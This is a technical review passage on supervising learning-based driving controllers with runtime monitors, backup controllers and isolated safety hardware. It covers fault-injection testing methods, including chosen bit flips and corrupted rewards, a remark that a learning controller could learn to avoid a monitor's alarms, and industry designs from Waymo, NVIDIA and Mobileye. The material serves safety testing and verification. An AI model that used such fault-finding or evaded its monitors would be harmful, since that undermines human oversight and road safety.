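| TransFuser++ alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
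| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Ten runs is a small sample, but completing seven routes instead of one is a clear improvement. Neither supervised car finished the route with an obstacle in its lane, because those runs ended when the car stopped.

TransFuser++ couldn't accept constraints from the supervisor, so the researchers tested that link with a different planner in another simulator, nuPlan. The car completed 29 of 39 routes by changing lanes before the supervisor had to brake. Nobody has tested both links in one system. All the tests assumed stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection.

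### Isolating the supervisor's software

A separate detector helps little if the learned software can crash the computer that runs both. Engineers could give the supervisor its own computer, but this adds weight, cost and power consumption. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) instead ran the supervisor and the learned software on one chip under a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines.

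The network machine runs the neural networks. The safety machine contains the monitor and the backup controller, and it alone operates the motors. Each has its own processor cores and memory, so a crash, an overload or a cyberattack in the network machine should not spread. The safety machine also has a watchdog, a timer that checks whether messages arrive on time. If the network's command is late, the backup controller's command replaces it.

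Nesti and colleagues first used this design to balance a pendulum on a rotating arm, with a network trained in simulation and not updated afterwards. The controller ran every 4 milliseconds and the monitor every 2. In 10,000 measurements, getting a command from the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The slowest was only 0.02 milliseconds short of the controller's 4-millisecond period, and a later command could exceed it, so the watchdog is essential. In one recorded run, a push sent the pendulum towards instability under the network's control, and the backup steadied it.

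Both the training simulator and the monitor's safety envelope came from models of the pendulum, so a modelling mistake could affect both. To check the envelope, Nesti and colleagues varied the model's parameters by 5% and tested states along the envelope's edge, and the backup recovered from all of them. This kind of test can show whether a slightly wrong mass or length matters, but it can't reveal an effect that the equations leave out, such as a loose joint.

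The second test used a small wheeled rover in a corridor about 2 metres wide, again with a fixed network. As the rover neared an obstacle, the safety machine limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it until a person gave permission to continue. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the supervisor issued a stop command within one 100-millisecond cycle. In a simulated attack, Nesti and colleagues doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 metres per second. The rover swerved more, but the supervisor limited its speed near the walls and it finished the course.

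The experiment shows that isolation can contain bad commands, but a single failure could still have affected both machines. The network received its distance measurements from the same lidar that the supervisor used, so both could have missed a glass door that the lidar did not detect. A power failure or a hypervisor fault could also have stopped both machines.

Isolation also made the rover harder to build. Its safety machine needed two processor cores, one more than the pendulum's, and the engineers had to divide the sensors and connection ports between the rover's two machines. Both ran Linux, although the safety machine had a stripped-down version without internet access. The pendulum's safety machine used a simpler real-time operating system, which makes its timing easier to predict.

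### Dividing duties between two channels

Isolation doesn't determine which part of the car should respond to a fault. In the supervisor architecture by Törngren and colleagues at KTH in Sweden, a nominal channel drives the car and a supervisor channel has its own sensors. One part of the supervisor checks the nominal channel while another continuously plans a safe manoeuvre, so a plan is ready when the supervisor takes over.

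The nominal channel also checks the supervisor, which can send a regular "live signal". If the signal stops, the nominal channel brings the car to a minimal risk condition while it still can. This would cut the time a dead supervisor goes unnoticed from perhaps 1,000 hours to a fraction of a second.

| Source of danger | Nominal channel's duty | Supervisor's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Other road users, or the car's mechanical parts | Detect it and respond | None |
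| Fault in the nominal channel | Detect its own errors | Detect broken limits and take over |
| Fault in the supervisor | Notice that the live signal has stopped | Detect its own errors |
| Fault common to both channels | None | None |
| Weak perception in either channel | Unsettled | Unsettled |

No channel handles common-cause faults while the car is driving, so engineers have to prevent them during design. The live signal doesn't reveal every fault either. If a programmer has entered the wrong braking distance, the supervisor can keep sending its signal every cycle and still intervene too late.

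The supervisor checks internal limits on the nominal channel, such as error reports or a difference between the planned path and the path driven. It also checks external limits on the traffic situation, which can catch faults that the internal checks miss. The nominal channel sends the supervisor its list of nearby objects to help with these external checks. That list should only supplement the supervisor's own sensors, since an object missing from it would otherwise be missing from both channels.

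Simpler, more cautious perception in the supervisor might catch some of what the nominal channel misses, but Törngren and colleagues warn that false alarms could create new dangers, such as hard braking for an obstacle that isn't there.

### Responding to several faults at once

When several faults occur together, the supervisor also needs an order of priority. In *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles*, Conejo, Puig and colleagues (2024) built a supervisor for an automated Renault Mégane that sets this order with a behaviour tree, a type of decision diagram. In each cycle, the supervisor checks the branches from left to right and carries out the response for the first hazard it finds.

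Hazards with the highest automotive safety integrity level take priority. The level is a grade from A to D based on how severe a hazard is, how often the car is exposed to it and how easily someone can control it. If two hazards have the same grade, the more probable one takes priority. A hazard's grade depends on the situation. Failing to follow the planned path or speed has grade D on a single-lane road with heavy traffic, bad weather and pedestrians trying to cross, and the response is emergency braking. In other situations, the same hazard may have grade B and a different response.

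The supervisor also uses probability to order its checks for each hazard. If any one of several events would cause the hazard, the supervisor checks the most probable event first. If the hazard requires several events together, it checks the least probable first, because the absence of any one event rules out the hazard.

Conejo and colleagues introduced single faults in 47 tests and several faults in 33, in simulation and then on the real car. The tests involved no online learning. On the real car, the supervisor identified the right event in an average of 94% of the fault tests and raised false alarms in 2% of normal cases. Detection took 0.10 to 0.15 seconds on average. In one test with a faulty steering command, the car stopped just over a second after detection.

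Early versions of the supervisor took over needlessly. Whenever the planned speed dropped for a bend or an obstacle, the car briefly exceeded it while slowing down, and the supervisor treated this as a fault. Conejo and colleagues had to adjust how long the car could exceed the planned speed before the supervisor reacted.

The supervisor's main weakness is that it identifies only one failure at a time. If the car leaves its path just as its brakes weaken, and the supervisor checks for path errors first, it orders emergency braking without accounting for the weak brakes. A safer design might check every condition before choosing a response, but it would react more slowly.

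### What a learned monitor leaves to verify

Engineers might avoid these gaps by training a monitor to recognise failures, as the learned failure predictors do, but they would then have to verify the monitor instead of the controller. Suppose the controller fails once in 10,000 hours and the goal is one unnoticed failure in 100 million hours. The monitor can miss at most 1 failure in 10,000. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need to test it on about 30,000 independent failures without a miss. Collecting that many on the road would take about 300 million hours of driving. Engineers could create the failures in a simulator, but they would then need evidence that the simulated failures resemble real ones.

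The evidence can also become outdated if the controller keeps learning, even if the monitor doesn't change. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) examines this effect in robot learning, where a vision-language model judges whether each attempt succeeded. Learning can remove the obvious failures, such as a robot stopping high above its target, and leave those where it stops just short.

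Suppose a monitor catches 95% of obvious failures and 50% of subtle ones. If the controller makes 90 obvious and 10 subtle failures, the monitor catches about 90% of the total. If learning reduces the obvious failures to 10 but doesn't reduce the subtle ones, the monitor catches only about 73%. The car is still safer, because the monitor misses an average of 5.5 failures instead of 9.5, but the 90% detection rate from the original test no longer holds.

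*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures for judging a monitor. Safety gain is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it, residual hazard is the danger that remains with the monitor in place, and availability cost is the useful operation lost. If a monitor prevents 8 of 10 crashes but causes 3 new ones by braking needlessly, the safety gain is 5 crashes and the residual hazard is also 5. The availability cost includes every trip the monitor interrupts needlessly. If it caused 9 new crashes instead of 3, the safety gain would be negative.

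A learned monitor is easier to justify if it can only add interventions to those of a verified monitor. If it misses a failure, the verified monitor still operates, so the main risk is needless braking. The lane information in *Synergistic Simplex* instead cancels braking that the verified detector would have triggered, so a wrong lane estimate can remove that protection.

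## Testing whether the supervisor works

An ordinary test drive reveals little about a supervisor, because the supervisor rarely has to intervene when the learning controller drives well. Engineers therefore use fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose and checking whether the supervisor keeps the car safe. They also need to run each test without the supervisor, since the car may stay safe without it.

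### A test procedure

A test could go as follows:

1. Choose faults from the specification, and state the limits the supervisor has to hold.
2. Run each scenario several times without a fault. These runs show how the car normally moves and how often the supervisor intervenes needlessly.
3. Inject a fault at a set moment, such as when the car enters a bend, with a set severity and duration.
4. Repeat the run with the supervisor off, keeping the starting state, traffic and random numbers the same.
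5. Vary the moment, severity, road surface and traffic, then combine faults.
6. Let the controller keep learning after the fault has gone, and test it again later. At twenty steps a second, a ten-second camera fault leaves 200 bad records in the learner's store, which may do harm only after many more updates.

In a simulator, engineers can save the state at each intervention and rerun from there with the learning controller still driving. If the car stays within its limits, the intervention may have been needless. They should repeat this with different traffic, because the supervisor may have acted on a 1 in 100 chance of a crash. If a supervised car crashes, they can rerun the simulation and switch to the backup half a second sooner. If that prevents the crash, the monitor was too slow. If no switching time prevents it, the backup was too weak for the situation.

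Supervisors are easier to compare if each one faces the same faulty commands. *Synergistic Simplex* did this by replaying recorded commands, so any difference in outcome came from the supervisors. But replay misses how a real learning controller might respond to the supervisor, for example by accelerating harder when it brakes.

Zheng and colleagues recommend concentrating tests near the edges of the safety envelope and around the change from normal to degraded operation. If the supervisor triggers at V = 0.65, for example, runs that start between 0.55 and 0.75 are more informative than runs that start in the middle of the lane. They also suggest using test results to set the monitor's thresholds. Engineers should then do the final test on new scenarios, because a threshold usually performs best on the runs they used to choose it.

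### What to record

| Measure | What engineers record |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Number and impact speed |
| Envelope violations | Number, duration and highest V |
| Missed interventions | Dangerous runs in which the supervisor acted too late or not at all |
| Needless interventions | Number per hour in which the learning controller would have stayed within its limits |
| Time to recovery | Time from the fault's first effect until the car is back inside the trigger boundary |
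| Trip completion | Share of trips finished within a set time |

Counting only collisions can miss a loss of safety. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car crossing a junction without traffic lights 18,356 times, and injected errors between its perception and control software in about half of the runs. The errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.1 overall, and by 5.2 when they hid another vehicle from the control software. A linear drift in the perceived positions of vehicles had no statistically clear effect on collisions, but it reduced the average closest distance to another vehicle from 8.6 to 7.1 metres.

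The effect of a fault also depended on the scenario. Rotating the perceived scene 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.2, while rotating it to the left had no clear effect. Nascimento and colleagues suggest that the direction of traffic at this junction may explain the difference. Testing a supervisor only with leftward rotations would therefore provide little evidence that it prevents collisions.

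### Testing early, late and corrupted learners

A controller that learns on the road makes different mistakes at different stages, so engineers need to save several versions of it for testing.

Early versions of a learned controller often make crude mistakes, which trigger the monitor and backup many times. But a supervisor that catches sudden swerves may still miss a slow drift towards the kerb.

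Later versions of a learning-based controller need fewer interventions, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to detect. These versions may also drive faster, depend on the supervisor, or have lost skills that earlier versions had. A controller trained through a dry summer may have become worse at driving on ice, so a test at the end of the summer should include icy roads.

**Corrupted versions** of the controller represent failures that normal learning may not produce during the test period. Engineers can reverse the reward for staying in the lane, label icy roads as dry or remove the cap on the size of updates, then let the controller learn for an hour. A controller trained with the lane reward reversed might steer smoothly and confidently out of its lane, and a monitor based on uncertainty could miss this. Engineers should repeat each run with several random seeds, because the seed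 alone can determine whether learning diverges, as it did in the simulated walkers.

Freezing each saved version of the controller makes its tests repeatable. Engineers should also run some tests with learning switched on, because a frozen controller can't learn to avoid the monitor's alarms. For those tests, they have to save the controller's stored experience and the optimiser's internal state as well as the parameters, since all three affect the next update.

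### Random faults and chosen faults

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues found in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) that random faults rarely cause an accident. Over several weeks, they injected 5,000 random faults into driving software from Nvidia and Baidu without causing a safety hazard. They then used their tool, DriveFI, to predict which faults would leave the car less room than it needed to stop. In under four hours, DriveFI selected 561 of 98,400 possible faults, and 460 of those caused hazards. Simulating all 98,400 would have taken 615 days. DriveFI's model of the car ignores skidding, so it could overlook faults that are dangerous only on a slippery road.

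*Kayotee* (2019), a related tool, compares each faulty run with the range of behaviour in fault-free runs. It counts a safety breach when the distance to a predicted collision is shorter than the stopping distance, or when the car's distance from the lane centre changes by more than half a metre. Jha, Tsai and colleagues tested Nvidia's software but published no numerical results, for proprietary reasons.

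In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected memory faults into the neural network of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Each fault flipped two bits in the network's stored parameters, an error that standard memory protection can't correct. They searched for the bits whose flips would most distort the planned path, and triggered the fault when the car was close to another vehicle or a lane edge. The tests ran in the CARLA simulator, and the network did not learn during them.

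| Bits flipped | Moment | Followed too closely | Left its lane | Hit the vehicle ahead | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Chosen | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Chosen | Chosen | 42% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Most of the increase came from choosing the bits. Choosing the moment mainly shortened the average time before a hazard, from 6.5 seconds to 3.6. Faults that steered the car to the right caused a hazard after 1.3 seconds on average. At the test's starting speed of 35 miles per hour, the car would travel about 20 metres in that time, so a supervisor would have to detect the fault and recover within that distance.

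Engineers could adapt this method to online learning by searching for the most harmful parameter change that one permitted update could make. They could then apply that change while the car is in a bend or close behind another car.

### Losing camera frames

*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) examined how lost camera frames affect two trained driving systems. One has separate software for perception, planning and control, while the other, PilotNet, uses a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. The table gives the share of runs each system completed in the manually prepared tests.

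| System and task | 1% of frames lost | 10% of frames lost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate modules, following a vehicle | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| Separate modules, sharp bend | 100% | 88.8% |
| Separate modules, overtaking | 97.1% | 54.6% |
| PilotNet, keeping its lane | 100% | 90.3% |
| PilotNet, sharp bend | 98.4% | 84.6% |

Testing the supervisor only on vehicle following would therefore make this fault seem almost harmless. Neither system was learning during these tests. An online learner could do worse over time if it stored and trained on the faulty images.

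Yuan and Kurdahi also trained a language model to write such tests, which cut the estimated preparation time from 12 hours to 10 minutes per type of fault. The generated tests ranked the three manoeuvres in the same order, but the completion rate for overtaking with 10% of frames lost was 62% instead of 55%. Generated tests may therefore be better for finding sensitive manoeuvres than for estimating failure rates.

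### The mission-level runtime assurance study

Few driving studies compare several supervisors under the same injected faults. The June 2026 study by Tsai and Hariri does so in highway-env, a simple driving simulator. Each trip had required checkpoints, restricted areas, a destination and a limited budget. The faults made the planner's commands delay or skip a checkpoint, approach or enter a restricted area, or waste the budget. Tsai and Hariri triggered the faults near the places where they would do the most harm. Some faults persisted and others partly cleared.

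The evaluation covered six configurations, each run 108 times, using three checkpoint layouts, three random seeds and varying traffic. ORCA, one of the comparison methods, avoids collisions by choosing velocities that keep moving vehicles apart.

| Supervisor | Trips completed | Faults detected | Entered a restricted area | Interventions per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
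| Checks the mission's present state | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Predicts driving safety | 48% | 0% | 31% | 2.8 |
| ORCA | 40% | 0% | 41% | 49.6 |
| Simplex for driving safety | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Predicts driving safety and mission progress | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

Detecting faults did not always help the car complete more trips. The monitor that checked only the present state detected 41% of the faults, but the car completed no more trips than it did without a supervisor. Tsai and Hariri found a similar pattern when they varied how far ahead the best monitor predicted. When it predicted one step ahead, it detected 97% of the commands that would make the trip impossible, but the car completed only 52% of trips and the supervisor intervened 16.8 times per trip. When it predicted four steps ahead, it detected 86% of those commands, the car completed 72% of trips, and interventions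 fell to 5.2 per trip.

Tsai and Hariri also analysed 30 failed trips under the best supervisor. It had intervened in all 30, but the backup, which followed the lane and slowed down, could not prevent the failure. Detection was late or absent in nine trips, and 21 involved dense traffic. They conclude that a stronger backup would help more than a better monitor.

Of those 30 failures, 24 involved driving safety, or 22% of all 108 runs. The study gives no matching figure for the other supervisors, so it can't show whether supervising the mission made driving safer. A full set of measures would have included collisions for every configuration.

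The smaller test used a fixed, trained network and had 36 runs per configuration. The car completed 28% of trips with the network alone, 25% with the Simplex supervisor and 75% with the mission supervisor. The rule-based planner also completed 75% with the mission supervisor, so the benefit did not depend on one source of commands.

The 95% confidence intervals in the main comparison are about ±9 percentage points. That calculation treats the 108 runs as independent, although they share three layouts and three seeds, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Even so, the increase from 44% to 73% is too big to dismiss as chance.

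### What each test setting can show

| Setting | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | How a fault changes the controller's output | How the changed output would affect the rest of the drive |
| Simulation | Crashes, rare faults, and exact repeats with and without a supervisor | Real tyres, sensors and computer delays, except as modelled |
| Hardware in the loop | Late commands, processor faults and switching delays | Real tyres and most sensor effects |
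| Scaled cars | Learning on a real machine, with real noise and delays | A full-size car's weight, suspension, tyres and speed |
| Closed tracks | Real grip, braking and steering | Unplanned behaviour by other road users, and most rare weather |
| Public roads | Real traffic, and how often the supervisor intervenes | Dangerous injected faults, exact repeats and unsupervised comparisons |

In tests on recorded drives, the car doesn't respond to the controller under test. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, added noise, fog and lighting changes to 1,996 recorded scenarios and gave them to Alpamayo R1, a driving model that plans a path and explains it in words. The heaviest noise raised the average error in the planned path from 2.0 to 2.3 metres. When a disturbance changed the explanation, the path changed 5.3 times as much as when the explanation stayed the same. A changed explanation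 could therefore be a useful warning sign, but the experiment can't show whether any of these paths would have led to a crash.

In hardware-in-the-loop tests, the driving software runs on the same type of computer as in the car, while a second computer simulates the road. Yuan and Kurdahi used an Nvidia Jetson for the driving software, which let them test processor faults and real computing delays. A supervisor that always switches in time on a powerful desktop may be too slow on the car's computer.

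Scaled cars have real tyres and motors, but engineers have to convert their speeds to full-size equivalents. With equal grip, a one-tenth-scale car at 2 metres per second needs the same sideways acceleration as a full-size car at 6.3 metres per second in a bend ten times as large. Times change by the same factor of about 3.2, so a delay of 0.1 seconds on the small car corresponds to about 0.32 seconds on the full-size one. Ten minutes of safe learning at 2 metres per second is therefore more like slow town driving than motorway driving.

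Tests on a closed track can show whether a supervisor works near the real limit of grip, as in the test of a safety filter with a person at the wheel. Engineers can make these tests safer with wide run-off areas and foam obstacles. They still can't repeat every test with the supervisor off, because some faults would wreck the car or injure someone.

### How many runs are enough

If a system fails with probability p in each run, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record still allows at 95% confidence:

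p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 runs, the limit is about 14%, so CogRun's 20 forest runs without a fall would be consistent with one fall in every seven runs. For more runs, the limit is close to 3/n. The last column assumes 12 minutes per run, Yuan and Kurdahi's figure for setting up and running one hardware-in-the-loop test.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Testing time |
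|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 4 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 20 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 200 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 600 hours |

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. If engineers allow for one failure, they need about 4,740 runs. If they repair the supervisor after a failure, they have to start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

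Similar runs provide less evidence than independent ones. Suppose engineers test the supervisor 30 times on each of 100 road layouts, and outcomes on the same layout have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + 29 × 0.1, or 3.9. The 3,000 runs provide as much evidence as about 770 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.4%.

The result also applies only to the mix of situations and faults in the test. The 5,000 random faults in the DriveFI study would put an upper bound of about 0.06% on the hazard rate for such faults, but DriveFI still found 460 faults that caused hazards.

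The calculation also fails for an online learner, because the system changes between runs. A learner that updates every second produces 3,600 versions in an hour, and testing each version 3,000 times, at 12 minutes per run, would take one test bench about 246 years. Testing a few saved versions is practical, but finding no failures in two of them does not put an upper limit on the failure rate of the versions in between.

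Engineers could instead treat a whole period of learning as one run. They would start from the released parameters, let the controller learn for 20 simulated hours under supervision, and record whether any violation occurred. They would repeat this with new traffic, weather and random seeds. After 3,000 periods without a violation, or 60,000 simulated hours, they could say that the complete learning process has less than a 0.1% chance of a violation in 20 hours. This result would hold only if real driving resembled the simulated periods, and it would not cover learning beyond 20 hours.

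### Testing against the worst commands

The supervisor can stay fixed while the controller learns, and it is meant to work whatever the controller commands. Engineers can therefore test it by replacing the controller with a program that searches for the most dangerous commands.

Take the earlier example of a car approaching a broken-down lorry at 20 metres per second. The supervisor switches to full braking at 42.5 metres, which allows for a delay of 0.3 seconds while the learning controller accelerates at 3 metres per second squared. Suppose the real delay is 0.4 seconds:

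- If the learning controller holds its speed, the car needs 41.3 metres and stops just in time.
- If it accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 45.7 metres and hits the lorry at about 6 metres per second.

Testing with the most dangerous command would reveal the extra delay, which a test with a sensible controller would miss. Here, the hardest acceleration is always the most dangerous command, so testing it also covers the milder ones. Steering is more complicated because a gentle turn into the next lane may be more dangerous than a sharp one that triggers the supervisor immediately.

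For steering, engineers could train a second learner in simulation and reward it for making the supervised car break a limit. This learner should be able to send late, missing or rapidly alternating commands, and to hold the car just inside the trigger boundary before a sudden turn. The search should also vary grip, sensor errors and computing delays within the limits the supervisor is designed to tolerate. Engineers can then widen those limits step by step to see how soon protection fails. A dangerous sequence may still exist if the search finds no violation, but the result is much stronger evidence than the same number of random commands would provide.

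This approach works less well if the supervisor also learns. If a backup fits its model to recent driving, earlier commands could give it misleading data, so the search would have to include those commands as well as the ones at the moment of danger. Engineers also need tests with the real learner to measure needless interventions and trip completion.

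## Supervisors in vehicles on public roads

Several companies run learned driving software on public roads with a second system checking it. Waymo, NVIDIA and Mobileye all describe training their software away from the car and installing it in releases, and none describes a controller that changes its own parameters while driving. Their vehicles therefore provide evidence about supervising fixed controllers. The companies publish far less detail than researchers do.

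### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's robotaxis plan their paths with a large learned model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies those paths. The company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the layer is needed because "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate."

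Waymo's layer has the same role as a Simplex monitor, but it isn't a simple, verified component. Waymo calls it AI-based and lists reinforcement learning among its techniques. The physical limits may work separately from the learned parts, which would let engineers verify them separately, but Waymo doesn't explain how the two interact.

It is also unclear how independent the layer is of the driving model. Waymo says the model produces the paths, "signals for trajectory validation" and a list of nearby objects that helps with safety checks during driving. If the layer relies on that list, it will miss objects that the driving model misses. Waymo may well give the layer other obstacle data, but neither post describes any. The posts also don't say what the car does after the layer rejects a path, how often that happens or how many rejections are unnecessary.

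Waymo's learning from real driving goes through these steps:

1. A learned "critic" searches the driving records for poor behaviour.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives and trains the driving model on them.
3. Engineers test the new version in a simulator, and the critic checks whether the problem has gone.
4. Waymo releases the version only after its safety process finds no unreasonable risk.

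Each car thus drives with a version that has passed tests. However, the driving model, simulator and critic all come from one foundation model, so a gap in that model could affect both the driving and the tests meant to expose it. Waymo also updates its maps continuously, so some of the controller's inputs may change between releases even though the controller does not.

### NVIDIA's two stacks

NVIDIA sells driving software and computers to carmakers. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes its driver-assistance system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. A learned system handles the whole task from sensing to driving and runs beside a "classical safety stack", with redundancy in sensing, planning and execution.

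For robotaxis, NVIDIA offers rule-based functions such as emergency braking as guardrails around a learned driving model. A hypervisor isolates the safety-critical functions, much as one did on the small rover with a separate safety machine. NVIDIA reports that the underlying operating system complies with ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety level, but this is little evidence that the learned model running on it is safe.

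As described, this is the closest of the three designs to Simplex, but NVIDIA doesn't publish the rule for choosing between the stacks. If the learned system plans to steer around a parked van and the classical system plans to stop behind it, NVIDIA's descriptions don't show which plan the car would follow. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions "independent safety checks" on the company's Alpamayo driving model but gives no details.

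The CLA was the best performer of 2025 in tests by Euro NCAP, Europe's independent car-safety assessor. Those tests cover crash protection and functions such as emergency braking and lane keeping, but they don't measure how often the classical stack catches the learned stack's mistakes.

NVIDIA trains its models in data centres and tests them there in simulation. In trucks that use software from the company Plus, learning also happens in the cloud, while the truck makes decisions 20 times a second on its own computer (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

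### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye treats errors of perception and errors of judgement separately. Engineers can count perception errors because questions such as whether there is a car ahead have factual answers. A judgement such as whether to pull out at a junction depends on what other drivers will do next, and sensible people may disagree about it. Mobileye handles judgement with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that replaces predictions of other drivers' behaviour with worst-case assumptions within stated limits.

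The best-known rule sets the gap to the vehicle ahead. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, the smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the car's speed, w is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and ρ is the car's response time. The formula assumes that the car accelerates at up to a during the response time and then brakes at b or more, while the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than B.

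Suppose both vehicles travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The car covers 10.4 metres while responding and 38.5 metres while braking, and the vehicle ahead needs 25 metres to stop, so the safe gap is about 24 metres. If the gap is smaller than this, the car must respond within ρ and brake at b or more. Other rules cover sideways distance, right of way and places where parked cars could hide a pedestrian.

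The safe gap depends heavily on the chosen limits. If the car's guaranteed braking is only 4 metres per second squared, the gap rises to 43 metres. The formula also gives no protection if the vehicle ahead stops instantly, because its braking then exceeds B.

Wider limits would cover more dangers but make the car less useful. Mobileye gives the example of a street lined with parked cars, where a child on a fast electric bike could appear at any moment. A car that allowed for this would have to drive very slowly and would block traffic. Mobileye wants regulators to decide which risks are reasonable, and the limits in the formula give them specific numbers to debate.

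Mobileye claims that a car following RSS will never cause an accident through its driving decisions. This doesn't rule out all accidents, because another driver can still hit the car, and the car can't keep a safe gap from a lorry it fails to detect.

### Mobileye's guardian and fallback

To reduce perception errors, Mobileye separates its sensors into two channels, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar. Each builds its own model of the surroundings, and Mobileye applies RSS to each. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes development cars the company has built that drive with only one of the channels, a useful test of whether either channel is sufficient on its own.

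Mobileye also needs a way to combine systems that disagree. Three systems can vote on whether to brake, but if they report three different positions for the lane, there may be no majority. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, propose a primary system, a guardian and a fallback. The car uses the primary system's answer if the guardian judges it valid, and the fallback's answer otherwise.

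They state that if each system fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combination fails with a probability of order ε². The combination fails in three cases:

- the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it (ε²);
- the primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is also wrong ((1 − ε)ε²);
- the primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong ((1 − ε)ε²).

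The total is 3ε² − 2ε³. If each system fails once in 1,000 hours, the combination fails about once in 333,000 hours. Common causes would make joint failures more frequent. Mobileye's slides include no measurements of the share of failures with common causes or of the three systems' failure rates.

According to Mobileye, the fallback is a second complete driving system, not a simple braking controller. Mobileye trains large networks offline and derives smaller ones from them for its chips.

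### Industry standards

Four documents guide most of the safety work on such systems. Regulators and carmakers refer to them, but the documents aren't themselves laws. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full ISO standard.

| Document and edition | Main concern | Fallback | Monitoring in service | Changes after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in electronics and software | Reach a defined safe state | Collect reports of faults | Analyse the effects and repeat the affected safety work |
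| ISO 21448 (2022) | Danger without a fault, such as weak perception | Reduce the risk of known weaknesses | Look for new hazards after release | Reassess the risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Machine-learning components | Surround the component with other protection | Check that the evidence still holds | Reassess the retrained component |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | The full safety argument for a vehicle without a human driver | Argue that degraded operation is safe | Track indicators that test the argument | Update the argument |

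All four allow for change, but they expect someone to assess it, which is impractical for a controller that updates every second.

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, explain why the ISO documents were not enough even for a controller that doesn't change. They describe the safety work behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour while the driver looks away from the road.

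Under ISO 26262, engineers check a system for departures from its specification, so they don't have to assess how the car handles potholes if the specification doesn't mention them. The standard also calls for them to fix every error they find, which is impossible for perception. For example, no current system can detect every pedestrian within 50 metres to an accuracy of 1 metre. ISO 21448 allows for imperfect perception, but Werling and colleagues find it vague about how to turn an acceptable crash rate for the whole car into targets for each component. ISO/PAS 8800 takes those targets as given.

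Supervision is easier in a car with an attentive driver. In one example, a simple limiter prevents a lane-keeping system from steering violently, and the driver corrects the gentler mistakes. The limiter needs no cameras, so engineers can develop it to the strictest safety level. It is a very basic safety filter and could presumably supervise a learned lane-keeper too. Without an attentive driver, someone or something else has to catch the gentler mistakes, which requires perception.

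Werling and colleagues therefore build redundant systems and measure the uncertainty in each part. Suppose three sensors are each tested on 1,000 pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. Allowing for the small sample, the estimated miss rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the car brakes when any two sensors detect a pedestrian, and their misses are independent, it fails to brake about 11 times in a million. If the complete car were tested as a black box, it would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate. Like other test results, these estimates don't apply to a detector that keeps learning.

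### The UN and EU rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. CTV News reported that countries voted on the same requirements under two treaties. Under one, the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the other, whose members write the rules into their own law.

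The rules under the 1958 agreement were not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still called the text a draft, with the provisional number 185. The regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the member countries object, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. At a January 2026 session, the US representative said the United States would publish its version for public comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

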